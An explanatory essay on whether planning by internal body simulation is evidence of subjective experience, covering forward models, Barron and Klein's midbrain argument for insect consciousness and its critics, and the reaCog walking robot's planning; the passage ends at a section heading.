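# Is planning by internal body simulation evidence of subjective experience?

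## What are internal body simulation and subjective experience?

Internal body simulation is the use of a model of one's own body to predict what a movement would lead to before making it. The model, which may be in an animal's nervous system or a robot's controller, represents the body's shape, its position and the movements it can make. Subjective experience is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to see a colour, have a sore foot or imagine oneself jumping a stream.

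In 2016, researchers disagreed about whether internal body simulation is evidence of subjective experience. Barron and Klein argued in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* that a brain's integrated model of its moving body is enough for basic subjective experience, and that insects have such a model. Schilling and Cruse, who had built a walking controller that plans with a body model, replied in *Avoid the hard problem* that simulation explains prediction and planning but does not justify inferring experience.

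### Forward models

The part of a body model that does the predicting is a forward model. As *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* defines it, a forward model takes an estimate of the body's current state and a copy of the motor command, and returns a prediction of the next state. In symbols:

x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the body at time t, for instance the angle and speed of every joint, u(t) is the motor command at that time, and the hat marks a prediction. The function f represents what the agent has learned or inherited about how its body responds to commands. The motor command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it, which physiologists call an efference copy, goes to the model.

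An inverse model runs the other way, from a desired result to a command that would bring it about. This is usually the harder direction. Schilling and Cruse (2012), in *What's Next*, give the example of the human arm, which has at least seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), so the hand can reach many nearby points in many different postures. Noise aside, a given command leads to one hand position, but a great many commands can often lead to the same position.

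Forward models are useful for more than planning, because sensory feedback arrives late. According to *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve*, the feedback reaching the human motor system is about 100 milliseconds old. A hand moving at two metres per second covers 20 centimetres in that time, so a controller that relied on feedback alone would be correcting a position the hand had already left. A forward model compensates for the delay by predicting the body's current state. It also helps a moving animal distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world, which biologists call the re-afference problem. If the model predicts how the scene should shift when the head turns, the animal can discount that much of the shift.

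### From prediction to a plan

A forward model can also predict more than one step ahead. It takes a state and a command and outputs a predicted state, which can be fed back in with the next command. Repeating this for a chain of n commands gives a predicted state n steps ahead, x̂(n). To plan, the agent also needs a rule V that scores each predicted outcome. The agent runs several candidate chains through the model, computes V(x̂(n)) for each, and sends the chain with the highest score to its muscles or motors.

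In an invented example of this procedure, a six-legged walker has stopped at a gap 10 cm wide. Positions are measured in centimetres from the near edge, so firm ground begins again at 10. The joint where the front leg meets the body is at −2, and the body's centre of mass is at −8. While the front leg is in the air, the foremost foot still on the ground is at −3, and the walker topples if its centre of mass moves ahead of that point. A command specifies how far the standing legs push the body forward and how far the front leg then reaches from its joint, up to a maximum of 9 cm.

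The forward model in this case is plain addition. A push moves the joint and the centre of mass forward by the same amount, and the foot lands at the joint's new position plus the reach. The landing margin is how far beyond the far edge the foot lands, and the balance margin is how far the centre of mass stays behind the foremost standing foot. The score is the smaller of these two safety margins, and a negative score means a fall.

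| Step on the model | Push | Reach | Predicted foot | Predicted centre of mass | Landing margin | Balance margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0 | 6 | 4 | −8 | −6 | 5 | −6 |
| Lunge | 6 | 8 | 12 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Short push, full stretch | 4 | 9 | 11 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary step would put the foot in the gap. The lunge would reach across with 2 cm to spare, but the walker would topple before the foot came down. The short push with the leg at full stretch would get the foot across and keep the walker upright, and it is the only one of the three movements that the walker actually performs.

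The prediction is accurate only if the body model is accurate. Suppose an accident had shortened the front leg by 2 cm and the model still used the old length. The simulated foot would land at 11 cm and the real one at 9 cm, in the gap. In longer plans, each prediction starts from the one before, so errors build up. The number of candidate plans also grows quickly, since three options at each of five steps make 243 chains. A planner can save computation by testing candidates one after another and stopping at the first acceptable one, which is roughly the "internal trial-and-error" that Schilling and Cruse propose for a walker that has run into a problem.

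### Online use, offline simulation and maps

Much of the evidence for body models concerns their online use, in which the model guides or corrects a movement as the agent makes it. Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel (2008), in *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand*, tested a patient, JD, who had lost much of her sense of where her limbs were. When JD moved her own hand to a landmark and then reached for a target without seeing the hand, she reached accurately. When her hand was moved to the landmark for her, her reaching was severely impaired. The natural explanation is that a forward model can estimate the hand's new position from a copy of the motor command, which is present only when the movement is active. JD's result is good evidence of a forward model, but not that she was comparing possible movements, which the task did not require.

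Offline simulation means running the model on an action that the agent is not carrying out, so the agent has to keep the motor command from reaching the body. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, which calls a forward model of this kind an "emulator", describes a system that suppresses the real motor command and sends a copy to the emulator, which then produces mock sensory information. Schilling and Cruse describe a design that does this with two switches. In normal walking, commands go to the legs and the leg sensors send signals back to the body model. When both switches flip, the real body stops and the commands drive only the body model. Schilling, Rohlfing and Cruse (2012), in *Prediction as Internal Simulation*, treat this decoupling as a requirement for planning. Without it, a walker could find out that the lunge would make it fall only by carrying it out.

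An animal could well have a forward model without being able to use it to try out actions in advance. It would still move quickly and accurately, and cancel the sensory effects of its own movements. Finding forward models in a species is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it may seem.

Some simulation does not represent a body. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* cites recordings from rats in mazes in which patterns of neural activity indicate that the animals were mentally simulating as they searched for food. But an agent can compare routes using only a map of places and a point that moves across it, as a phone's navigation software does. The walker at the gap could not have solved its problem this way, because the solution depended on the length of a leg and the position of a centre of mass. Real animals presumably combine the two kinds of simulation, as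 a monkey must when it picks a path through branches it can reach, but evidence that an animal uses a map is not enough to show that it also models its body.

### Experience, access and reflection

"Consciousness" has several meanings, and the relevant one here is experience. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the usual description: a creature is conscious if and only if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, from its own point of view. A bat finds its way by sonar, and people may never be able to imagine what that is like for the bat. If it is like anything for the bat, the bat has experience. A creature can meet this criterion without language, cleverness or self-knowledge. Nagel chose bats over wasps or flounders because people are less confident that animals more distant from mammals have any experience, and he thought it "very difficult to say in general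 what provides evidence of it".

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) distinguished experience, which he called phenomenal consciousness, from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in rationally controlling action and speech. Block did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states.

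Block's main illustration is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they can often tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information unprompted, so they appear to lack both access and experience. Block then imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself. This patient would just know that there is an X on his blind side, and could reason and act on that knowledge, but would report no visual experience of the X, so he would have access without experience. Block presented this as a conceptual possibility and doubted that any actual patient has superblindsight. His example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been hammering outside for some time. In Block's view, this person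 heard the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

Reflexive consciousness, which Block calls monitoring consciousness and others call metacognition, is a system's representation of its own mental states, such as the thought that one is in pain. A body model represents legs and joints, not mental states, so an agent could have an excellent one without reflexive consciousness. Block also resisted equating self-monitoring with experience, noting that ordinary laptops scan their own internal states.

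Planning by body simulation fits best under access consciousness. The predicted result of the lunge is available to the process that selects the next movement, and it changes what the walker does. Schilling and colleagues claim access consciousness for their own system on similar grounds, and they explicitly distinguish it from metacognition and phenomenal consciousness. Even this claim depends on how widely the information must be available. Block had in mind information that can serve as a premise for reasoning in general, and a result that feeds only into leg commands falls well short of that.

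Block warned against observing a function that access consciousness plainly serves and then attributing that function to experience. This mistake is easy to make with planning, because people who plan a difficult step often experience imagining it.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) reject Block's division in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*. They argue that phenomenal content and access are two necessary conditions for consciousness, and that neither is a type of consciousness by itself. Phillips replies in *In defense of a distinction* that Block's distinction can be restated in terms of conditions without losing anything, and that redefining "consciousness" cannot settle whether experience ever occurs without access. This disagreement matters less here because both sides allow that access does not logically entail experience. Mudrik and colleagues give the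 example of an AI system, which could have access to its internal states without being conscious.

### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, called this difficulty the "hard problem", which is now its best-known name. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a system discriminates stimuli, integrates information, reports its states or controls its behaviour. These may take a century or two of work, but it is clear that finding a mechanism that performs the function would solve them. The hard problem is to explain why performing any such function is accompanied by experience.

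The table and the rules above it fully explain how the walker at the gap chose its step. Anyone who accepts that explanation and still asks how the walker planned has misunderstood what planning is. But it would be reasonable to ask whether it was like anything for the walker to simulate the lunge, and nothing in the table bears on the answer. Chalmers draws the same contrast between experience and genes. Once biologists have shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, there is no further question of how DNA comes to be a gene.

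Chalmers took the phrase "explanatory gap" from Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), which compares two statements: that heat is the motion of molecules, and that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a kind of nerve fibre). The physics of moving molecules explains what heat does, and that is more or less all there is to explain about heat. The physiology of C-fibres may explain what pain does, such as making an animal pull its foot away, but it doesn't explain why the firing hurts. The philosopher Saul Kripke had earlier argued that pain is not identical to a brain state. Levine recast that argument as a claim about what people can explain.

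At least for now, no one can start from the definition of a forward model, or of planning, and deduce that the planner feels something. This gap does not prove that body simulation and experience are unrelated. Chalmers himself writes that experience arises from a physical basis, and he allows that it may turn out to have a function. Nagel remarked that one could ascribe functional states to robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing, but he added in a footnote that perhaps no such robots are possible, and that if so, analysing the concept of experience would not reveal it.

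Evidence can be good without proving its conclusion. Dark clouds are evidence of rain even to people who know nothing about condensation. To define evidence of experience, we compare two probabilities. E is the hypothesis that an agent is capable of having any experience at all, and S is the finding that it plans by simulating its body. P(E) is the probability one would give to E based on everything else known about the agent, and P(E | S) is the probability after learning S. If the two are equal, S is not evidence of experience. If P(E | S) is larger, S is evidence, and the question is how much larger it is. E does not require the agent to feel the simulation itself. An animal might plan its steps without any experience of doing so and still feel pain.

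## Why might a brain's model of the moving body be a sign of experience?

Barron and Klein, a neurobiologist and a philosopher, start from the human brain and work outwards to insects. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human midbrain supports the capacity for subjective experience.
2. It does this by building a unified model of the moving body in its surroundings, weighted by the body's needs.
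3. The insect brain does the same job.
4. Therefore insects have the capacity for subjective experience.

The midbrain is the short top section of the brainstem. It lies beneath the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that most theories of human consciousness focus on. Barron and Klein use "midbrain" loosely to include neighbouring structures such as the basal ganglia, which help select movements, and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and other bodily needs.

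Insects have no midbrain in the anatomical sense, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise. If the human midbrain supported experience because of its particular cells or chemistry, a similar function in insects would be weak evidence that they have experience. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, calls this a kind of argument from analogy, but one backed by a specific theory. The theory specifies which of the many resemblances between insects and people is supposed to matter.

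In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, Klein and Barron (2016) draw a conclusion only about the capacity to have any experience at all, which they distinguish from the contents of experience at a given moment. Someone who loses the visual cortex to a stroke loses some of those contents, and may stop seeing but still hear music and feel pain. A general anaesthetic seems to stop experience of every kind. They attribute much of the content of human experience to the cortex and the capacity to the midbrain. They set aside reflexive consciousness because they believe an animal can be aware without reflecting on its awareness.

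### Why a moving animal needs a model of itself

The second premise comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that the problems of having mobile, image-forming eyes shaped the vertebrate brain. One is the re-afference problem, in which every turn of the eyes sweeps the whole scene across the retina. Another is that the senses no longer give matching locations for things.

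Suppose a monkey hears a twig snap. Its eyes are turned 20 degrees to the right of its nose, and the image of the twig falls 10 degrees to the right of the centre of its gaze. The twig is therefore 30 degrees to the right of its nose, which is the direction its ears register. If its head is also turned 15 degrees to the right of its chest, the arm has to reach in yet another direction:

direction from the chest = neck angle + eye angle + position on the retina = 15 + 20 + 10 = 45 degrees

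When the monkey moves its eyes to look at the twig, the last two numbers change to 30 and 0. The total stays at 45 because the twig has not moved.

Klein and Barron argue that it is more efficient to bring the senses together in one model and remove the effects of the animal's own movement there than to correct each sense separately. With separate corrections, vision, hearing and touch would each need their own signals about the eyes, neck and trunk, and the brain would repeat much the same calculations for each sense. Combining the senses should also give a more accurate result, because they carry different evidence about how the body is moving. The inner ear detects the rotation of the head, while sensors in the muscles and joints register the angle of the neck.

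Merker places this function in the mammalian superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain, as do Klein and Barron. The superior colliculus contains layered maps of visual, auditory and tactile space, and it also receives signals about eye position and head movement. In species with other spatial senses, such as echolocation, it receives input from those senses too.

An animal needs more than a map of its surroundings to decide what to do. Merker divides that decision into three parts: motivation, which ranks the animal's needs; target selection, which picks something to approach or avoid; and action selection, which picks a movement. Separate systems could handle these one at a time, but the best choice in each depends on the others. For example, a thirsty antelope running downhill may do better to head for the farther of two pools if the nearer one is behind it. The best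 choice changes if the antelope is exhausted or there is a lion at the farther pool.

Merker proposes that the brain saves effort by settling needs, targets and movements together. This requires a common format in which they can affect one another directly, and he thinks that format is a running simulation. The simulation is a neural "body" inside a neural "world", in shared coordinates, with the animal's needs influencing which objects get its attention. The superior colliculus supplies the world, the basal ganglia supply information about actions, and the hypothalamus and the grey matter around the midbrain's central canal supply the needs.

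Merker then identifies this simulation with the world that people experience. People seem to look out from a single point behind the bridge of the nose, and he argues that the simulation's coordinates have their origin there. He also uses the theory to explain why some bodily processes become conscious only at times. Breathing goes unnoticed until the gases in the blood leave their normal range, which causes a panicky feeling of suffocation. The animal may then have to act on its surroundings, for example to clear its airway, so a need that had been met automatically becomes relevant to choosing a target and an action.

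The fit between the model and human experience is a reason to look for the basis of that experience in this system. But we already know that humans have experience, so the fit doesn't show that every brain with such a model has it.

### Evidence that the midbrain matters

Some of Merker's best evidence comes from surgery. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing areas of cortex under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed awake and talked so the surgeons could find the areas they needed to spare. In a book drawing on 750 of these operations, Penfield and Jasper reported that removing even large pieces of cortex never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Patients who had an entire hemisphere removed lost abilities and kinds of information but remained conscious.

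Penfield and Jasper also noticed that electrical stimulation of the cortex, which sometimes set off seizures by accident, had over the years produced every kind except the full pattern of an absence seizure. In an absence seizure, a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on, often without knowing that anything has happened. Jasper and a co-worker could produce the corresponding brain activity in cats by stimulating the thalamus, which lies deep beneath the cortex. Penfield and Jasper concluded that the key mechanism of consciousness was also beneath the cortex.

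The operations show that consciousness can survive the loss of many different parts of the cortex, but not that it can survive the loss of all of them at once. Merker notes that massive damage to both sides of the cortex typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state, awake but apparently unaware. He argues that this happens because the damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives much input from the cortex.

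A 1966 experiment on cats makes this explanation more plausible. James Sprague removed the visual areas on one side of a cat's cortex, and the cat stopped responding to anything it saw on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cat began turning towards objects again. The first operation had upset the balance between the two colliculi, and the second partly restored it. A deficit that seems to be cortical can therefore lie partly in the midbrain. But the cat recovered little beyond turning towards moving things and approaching them. It still could not tell visual patterns apart, and it may have regained only blindsight.

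Klein and Barron also cite evidence from anaesthesia. They write that many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex and that renewed activity there predicts when people will emerge from anaesthesia, coma or a vegetative state. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson (2016) concluded that the midbrain premise is "probably not" true and that Klein and Barron have "certainly not" made a compelling case for it. He pointed out that one of the studies they rely on, by Långsjö and colleagues, describes minimal cortical activity as necessary.

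Klein and Barron (2016) quote the passage at greater length in *Insect consciousness*, their response to 19 commentaries. According to Långsjö and colleagues, a conscious state returns before the cortex has recovered the processing needed for rich experience. Klein and Barron add that very little of the cortex was active apart from the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Damage to this region on one side usually disturbs the control of emotion, while damage on both sides can leave people who neither move nor speak, though there is substantial evidence that they are still conscious. This is a fair defence of how they used the study, but some of the cortex was still active, and people waking from an anaesthetic have a cortex throughout.

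Children born with hardly any cortex provide a more direct test. In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other injury before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative. Merker cites a 1999 report by Shewmon and colleagues, who assessed four such children in favourable conditions and found all four conscious by the usual standards of a neurological examination.

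Merker joined an internet group for the children's parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families in October 2004. He saw children smile, laugh, cry and arch their backs in displeasure. They reacted differently to familiar people than to unfamiliar ones, and had favourite toys and tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on a toy. The children also have absence seizures, which their parents recognise. Merker regards this as weighty evidence, because a child who loses consciousness during a seizure must have been conscious before it.

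Most children with hydranencephaly keep some remnants of cortex. Merker doubts that the remnants explain what he saw, because visual cortex survives more often than auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear better than they see. This is a good argument against one alternative explanation, but the evidence overall is still thin and informal. It rests on a single published clinical report and on observations by parents and by a researcher whose own theory predicted the result.

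### Is the midbrain enough?

The philosopher Christopher Hill thinks most of this evidence supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, points out that if interfering with the midbrain suspends consciousness, then the midbrain is necessary for consciousness but may not be sufficient, just as a television needs its power cable but also needs other parts to show a film.

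Hill argues that to establish sufficiency, Merker has to find conscious people with little or no cortex, and that the children's behaviour is too primitive to show that they are conscious. (Hill calls their condition hydrocephalus, which is a different and milder disorder, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) People with blindsight can also orient to objects and track them without consciously seeing them. The children's smiles and cries could be signs of unconscious needs, designed to draw care from parents. This explains smiling better than it explains how a child has learned to switch on a favourite toy, though such simple learning may not require experience either.

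Klein and Barron reply that they claim only that the midbrain supports the capacity for experience. Whether a creature has an experience at a given time, and what it experiences, may depend on many other structures. They cautiously accept Merker's view that people can be conscious without a cortex, but say their argument does not depend on it. They likewise treat blindsight as a loss of visual content in someone who is still capable of experience.

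This reply creates a problem for Klein and Barron's argument about insects. If the human midbrain cannot produce any experience without help from a cortex, an insect might have everything that the midbrain contributes and still never experience anything. To reach their conclusion, Klein and Barron would need to add that the cortex became essential to experience only in animals that evolved one.

Mallatt and Feinberg (2016), who are mostly supportive but find parts of Merker's theory controversial, suggest that functions of older brain structures came to depend on the cortex as it evolved in mammals. Klein and Barron find the idea intriguing, and note that an animal that has lost its cortex differs from one that never had one. They may well be right, but if so, human patients are no longer a direct example of a midbrain supporting experience by itself, and the case for insects depends on a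 reconstruction of how brains evolved.

Brian Key, a neuroscientist who also argues that fish do not feel pain, rejects the midbrain premise. He first objected in a letter with Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) treats the letter as an example of the view that nothing is known about whether other species are conscious, the opposite extreme from Barron and Klein's paper. In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), Key argues that no scientifically plausible theory locates experience in the midbrain. If midbrain processing is unconscious in people, finding similar processing in insects is not evidence about whether they have experience.

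Key recommends looking for two other things. One is an "observer" network that monitors the networks processing sensory information and represents what they are doing. The other is the ability to condense detailed sensory data into statistical summaries small enough to fit into working memory, the brain's limited store for information in current use.

Klein and Barron are wary of the observer network, which seems to them close to putting a second brain inside the first to watch it. They reply that insects already have summaries, because neurons in the smell and vision areas of the insect brain produce statistical ones that help the animal recognise important stimuli. They doubt that Key would count this as evidence of experience, and his argument doesn't require him to, because he offers both properties only as necessary conditions.

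Key's neurological objection is harder to dismiss. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) describes the view that human experience requires the cortex as the consensus in neuroscience. It also criticises Merker for relying on the movements of children with hydranencephaly and of rats without a cortex. Merker had reported that such rats still groom, swim, play and mate, and that females can raise pups. This behaviour is evidence of experience only if it requires experience, which is the point in dispute. Klein and Barron concede that the existing evidence cannot settle whether the cortex is essential.

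### Did they explain experience or redefine it?

The insect biologist Shelley Adamo objected instead that Barron and Klein had merely defined subjective experience as a kind of integration. If "experience" just means combining information about the body and its surroundings in one model, it is easy to show that many animals have it. But we would still not know whether it is like anything to be a bee.

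*Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* introduces experience with Nagel's phrase, "something it is like". Barron and Klein call this definition "ostensive", meaning that it points to experience without saying what experience consists of. They then propose a mechanism for experience, which they allow could be wrong. Some of their wording does suggest that they define experience as integration. They write that an integrated representation of the world from the animal's perspective is sufficient for subjective experience, and Hill takes them to mean that a subjective experience is a model of this sort. But if they had defined experience that way, they would not have needed evidence from surgery and anaesthesia.

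So Adamo's charge misdescribes the argument, but it draws attention to the second premise, which has the least support. Besides building models, the brainstem keeps the rest of the brain awake. In the 1940s, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating small groups of cells in the brainstem activated the whole cortex, and experimental damage there could leave animals comatose. Someone with an injured midbrain might therefore lose consciousness because the model is gone, or because nothing is rousing the cortex any longer. The clinical evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations, and only the first would support the case that insects have subjective experience.

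In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) openly assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness. They then ask what those structures compute, and treat similarities between that computation and conscious experience as evidence that they have described the computation correctly. They do not try to prove from first principles that the computation produces experience, which they say would amount to solving the hard problem.

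### From the midbrain to the insect brain

Merker did not originally extend his theory to insects. In 2007 he described the insect brain as in some sense only the front one in a chain of ganglia (clusters of nerve cells), and not necessarily in command of the others. An ant's body can survive without its brain and, with the right stimulation, still perform many of its usual complex behaviours, whereas a vertebrate dies within seconds of losing its brain.

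Klein and Barron consider this picture outdated. Small, precisely placed lesions near the centre of an insect's brain can abolish its voluntary behaviour, which suggests that the brain really does command the body. They then match the parts of the two systems by the jobs they do:

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body in its surroundings | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
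| Registering bodily needs | Hypothalamus and connected nuclei | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Learning from experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

The first row matters most. The central complex is a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. It receives spatial information from several senses, including the direction of polarised light, moving objects in view, and the position of the insect's own body, and it corrects some of this information for the insect's own movement. Insects need the central complex for orienting and reaching. Whether it unifies the senses as the superior colliculus does is an empirical question.

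The parts in the table look very different and vary greatly in size. A honey bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, compared with about 68 million in a mouse's and 86 billion in a person's. Klein and Barron argue that numbers matter only if a brain has too few neurons for the required organisation, and that insects have enough. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is larger than an entire bee brain, but bees perform comparable functions with a few widely branching neurons.

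Merker found this part of the argument persuasive, at least in outline. In a 2016 commentary, Merker welcomed their review for correcting the impression that insects behave without central integration, and suggested ways to test their proposal.

If the argument is right, experience is probably very old. Lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split early from other vertebrates, have all the main parts of the midbrain system, and crustaceans and arachnids have structures related to the insect central complex. Barron and Klein therefore trace the origins of experience to the Cambrian period, which began more than 500 million years ago.

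### Where they draw the line

Most animals with a nervous system combine some information, so without a lower limit the theory would cover nearly all of them. Klein and Barron exclude many animals, all plants and, as far as they know, every existing artefact. Box jellyfish and nematode worms illustrate what Klein and Barron think the excluded animals lack.

Box jellyfish swim well and hunt, using eyes with lenses, but their nervous system has no centre. Each sense organ separately influences the muscles near it, and the jellyfish steers because different parts of its body contract differently. No part of it puts together a single picture of where it is and what surrounds it, though an observer might easily assume otherwise from its behaviour. Merker had used the same animal as his example of a creature that moves in response to its surroundings without experiencing them. He stressed that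 he ruled out experience because of how its nerve net is arranged, not because it is simple.

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has a centralised nervous system. It can detect heat, touch, chemicals and harmful stimuli, and it has internal senses for its bodily state and the passage of time. It combines these signals, learns from them and remembers what it has learned for a while. But according to Klein and Barron, it has no spatial senses, so it cannot locate itself or represent where one thing is in relation to another. When food runs out, it moves around more and disperses at random, whereas hungry ants, bees and rodents return to places where they found food before, even though none may be left.

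The theory requires an animal to have a centre that models space. The jellyfish has no centre, and the worm has one that does not model space. The theory therefore differs from views on which integrating information is enough for experience, since the worm integrates a good deal of information but does not meet the theory's requirements for experience.

However, these exclusions are predictions of the theory, and nobody has an independent way to check them. The worm reacts to harmful stimuli and learns, so someone who thinks pain is the most basic form of experience might well include it. Klein and Barron still exclude the worm in *Phenomenal interface theory*, but their explanation now emphasizes how it handles competing needs. Its drives operate in parallel and inhibit one another, whereas on their account an animal with experience converts its senses, needs and stored values into a common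 framework before comparing its options. If the worm turned out to have some sense of space, it would pass the 2016 test but could still fail this one.

### A model for moving or a model for planning?

Klein and Barron's theory does not seem to require planning, although they mention that there is no evidence that nematodes plan when explaining why they exclude them. They describe their notion of modelling as "relatively lightweight" and add that it does not require "offline, non-dynamic representations". A brain can build its model afresh from moment to moment, without storing a fixed picture of the world. They treat the process of bringing information together as what matters.

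The word "simulation", which appears in both Merker's work and Barron and Klein's, can obscure this. When Barron and Klein write that the midbrain simulates the state of the moving animal in space, they mean the animal's present state. The model is used online, keeping track of where the body is and what is around it while the animal acts. Offline simulation would be a further ability, which they don't mention in their premises.

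The 2025 version of the theory comes a little closer to planning. It requires the brain to estimate the value of several possible actions separately for each need, so that a foraging bee can weigh nectar against pollen and both against the risk of meeting a predator. But an animal can have such estimates without simulating anything. A bee may prefer blue flowers because they have held plenty of food before, just as the walker at the gap might have learned from earlier falls to avoid lunging. To plan, the walker would have to predict the result of this particular lunge. Klein and Barron state that consciousness does not require a rich inner world in which the animal moves about to plan its actions.

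On Barron and Klein's theory, planning can be evidence of experience only by being evidence that an agent has the kind of model they describe, which unifies its senses, locates its moving body and takes account of its needs. Let M be the finding that an agent has such a model. As before, E is the hypothesis that the agent is capable of experience, and S is the finding that it plans by simulating its body. If Barron and Klein are right that M is sufficient for E, then P(E | M and S) is no higher than P(E | M), because M already guarantees E.

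Planning by internal body simulation is an unreliable clue to a unified model of the moving body. A fly could use such a model to steer skilfully without ever planning anything. The walker at the gap does plan, but its model represents only a front leg and a centre of mass, and leaves out hunger, fatigue and any scene gathered from several senses.

Barron and Klein and their critics are therefore partly arguing about different abilities. Schilling and Cruse's reply counts against anyone who treats planning itself as the sign of experience. Barron and Klein can answer that they require less than planning in one respect and more in another. But this answer relies heavily on their requirement that the model be "unified". Simple forward models that cancel the effects of an animal's own movements are probably far more common than planning, and Barron and Klein do not want to attribute experience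 to everything with such a model. They need evidence that experience depends on bringing the senses, the body and its needs together in a single model, and studies of damaged and anaesthetised brains have not isolated that factor.

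## Does a robot that plans with a model of its own body experience anything?

Engineers can put a body model into a machine and see what it adds, whereas nobody can remove the body model from a human midbrain and leave everything else in place. Holk Cruse, a biologist at Bielefeld University who studies how insects walk, and his colleague Malte Schilling built a body model into reaCog, a network of artificial neurons that controls a six-legged walker. They argued against Barron and Klein that if a unified model of the moving body were enough for experience, reaCog should have experience, and they see no grounds for thinking that it does.

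### How reaCog walks

In *Mental States as Emergent Properties* (2015), Cruse and Schilling built reaCog on Walknet, an older controller that they and their colleagues had based on experiments with stick insects. In Walknet, each leg has its own controller with two main procedures, each a small neural network that produces one kind of movement. The swing procedure lifts the leg and carries it forward. The stance procedure keeps the foot on the ground and pushes the body along. A leg switches from swing to stance when its foot touches the ground, and back to swing when it has moved far enough to the rear. Neighbouring controllers also exchange a few signals. For instance, while a hind leg is in the air, its controller keeps the leg in front of it from lifting.

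No part of Walknet stores a gait. When the walker moves fast, its local rules produce the tripod gait of a running insect, in which three legs swing while the other three support the body. At lower speeds, more legs stay on the ground.

Motivation units determine which procedure controls a leg at any moment. A motivation unit is an artificial neuron whose output, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the output of a procedure, so a procedure whose unit is at 0 has no effect. A leg's swing and stance units inhibit each other, which keeps them from being active at the same time. Other units, such as "walk", "forward" and "backward", influence whole groups of units, so the procedures for stepping backwards stay in the network but are inactive during forward walking.

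The 2015 walker has 22 joints, three in each leg and four between the segments of its body. Six numbers specify the body's position and orientation, so the controller has 16 further degrees of freedom to control at every moment. The leg controllers can often do this by themselves because the body and the ground link the legs mechanically. On a tight curve, though, the inner and outer legs have to move quite differently, and local control is no longer enough.

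reaCog's body model is a recurrent neural network (one whose outputs feed back into it) that settles only into postures the real body could adopt. Cruse and Schilling compare it to a puppet. The controller pulls the puppet's head in the direction of travel, the puppet's standing legs follow, and the changes in its joint angles become commands for the real joints. The network can also correct a faulty sensor reading, because a wrong angle doesn't fit with the others. It can predict where the feet will be for a given set of joint angles, so it works as a forward model as well as an inverse one. In ordinary walking, the controller uses the model only online, while the real body is moving.

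### How reaCog plans

*ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (Schilling and Cruse, 2017) explains the planning with an example. The walker's left hind leg is far back and needs to lift, but the left middle leg and the right hind leg have both landed unusually far forward. If the left hind leg lifted, nothing would support the rear of the body and the walker would topple backwards. The procedures for forward walking cannot solve this problem.

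A stability detector responds as soon as the leg's swing unit becomes active, before the foot leaves the ground. Its signal stops the walker and flips a switch that sends motor commands to the body model instead of the body. The leg controllers keep working as they would in real walking, but they move a simulated body.

The same signal starts a search through the network's procedures, including those that don't belong to forward walking. Activation starts at the leg in trouble and spreads through a layer of units arranged like the legs, so procedures for nearby legs tend to come up first. Random noise varies the order. Another layer picks a single procedure that isn't already active, and a third records earlier attempts.

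The selected procedure then runs on the body model for 400 time steps, equivalent to four seconds or three to four stepping cycles. If the simulated walker becomes unstable, reaCog resets the model to the real body's posture and keeps searching. If it stays upright, the switch flips back and the real legs carry out the movement. If the movement fails in practice, the search begins again from the new posture.

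In the run that Schilling and Cruse describe, the search first produced a stance movement of the left hind leg, but the simulated walker became unstable when that leg had to lift. The next candidate was a backward swing of the left middle leg, which reaCog otherwise uses only for walking backwards. This put a foot far enough back to support the body while the hind leg lifted. The walker returned to a regular gait after about one more step.

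ReaCog plans ahead in a modest sense, because it accepts or rejects movements based on their predicted results, though it searches only for a movement that keeps it upright, not for the best one. This planning requires only about six control units and the three search layers, added to a body model that the walker already needed for curves. ReaCog is good evidence for Schilling and Cruse's main conclusion that planning doesn't require a large brain.

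### The 2017 tests

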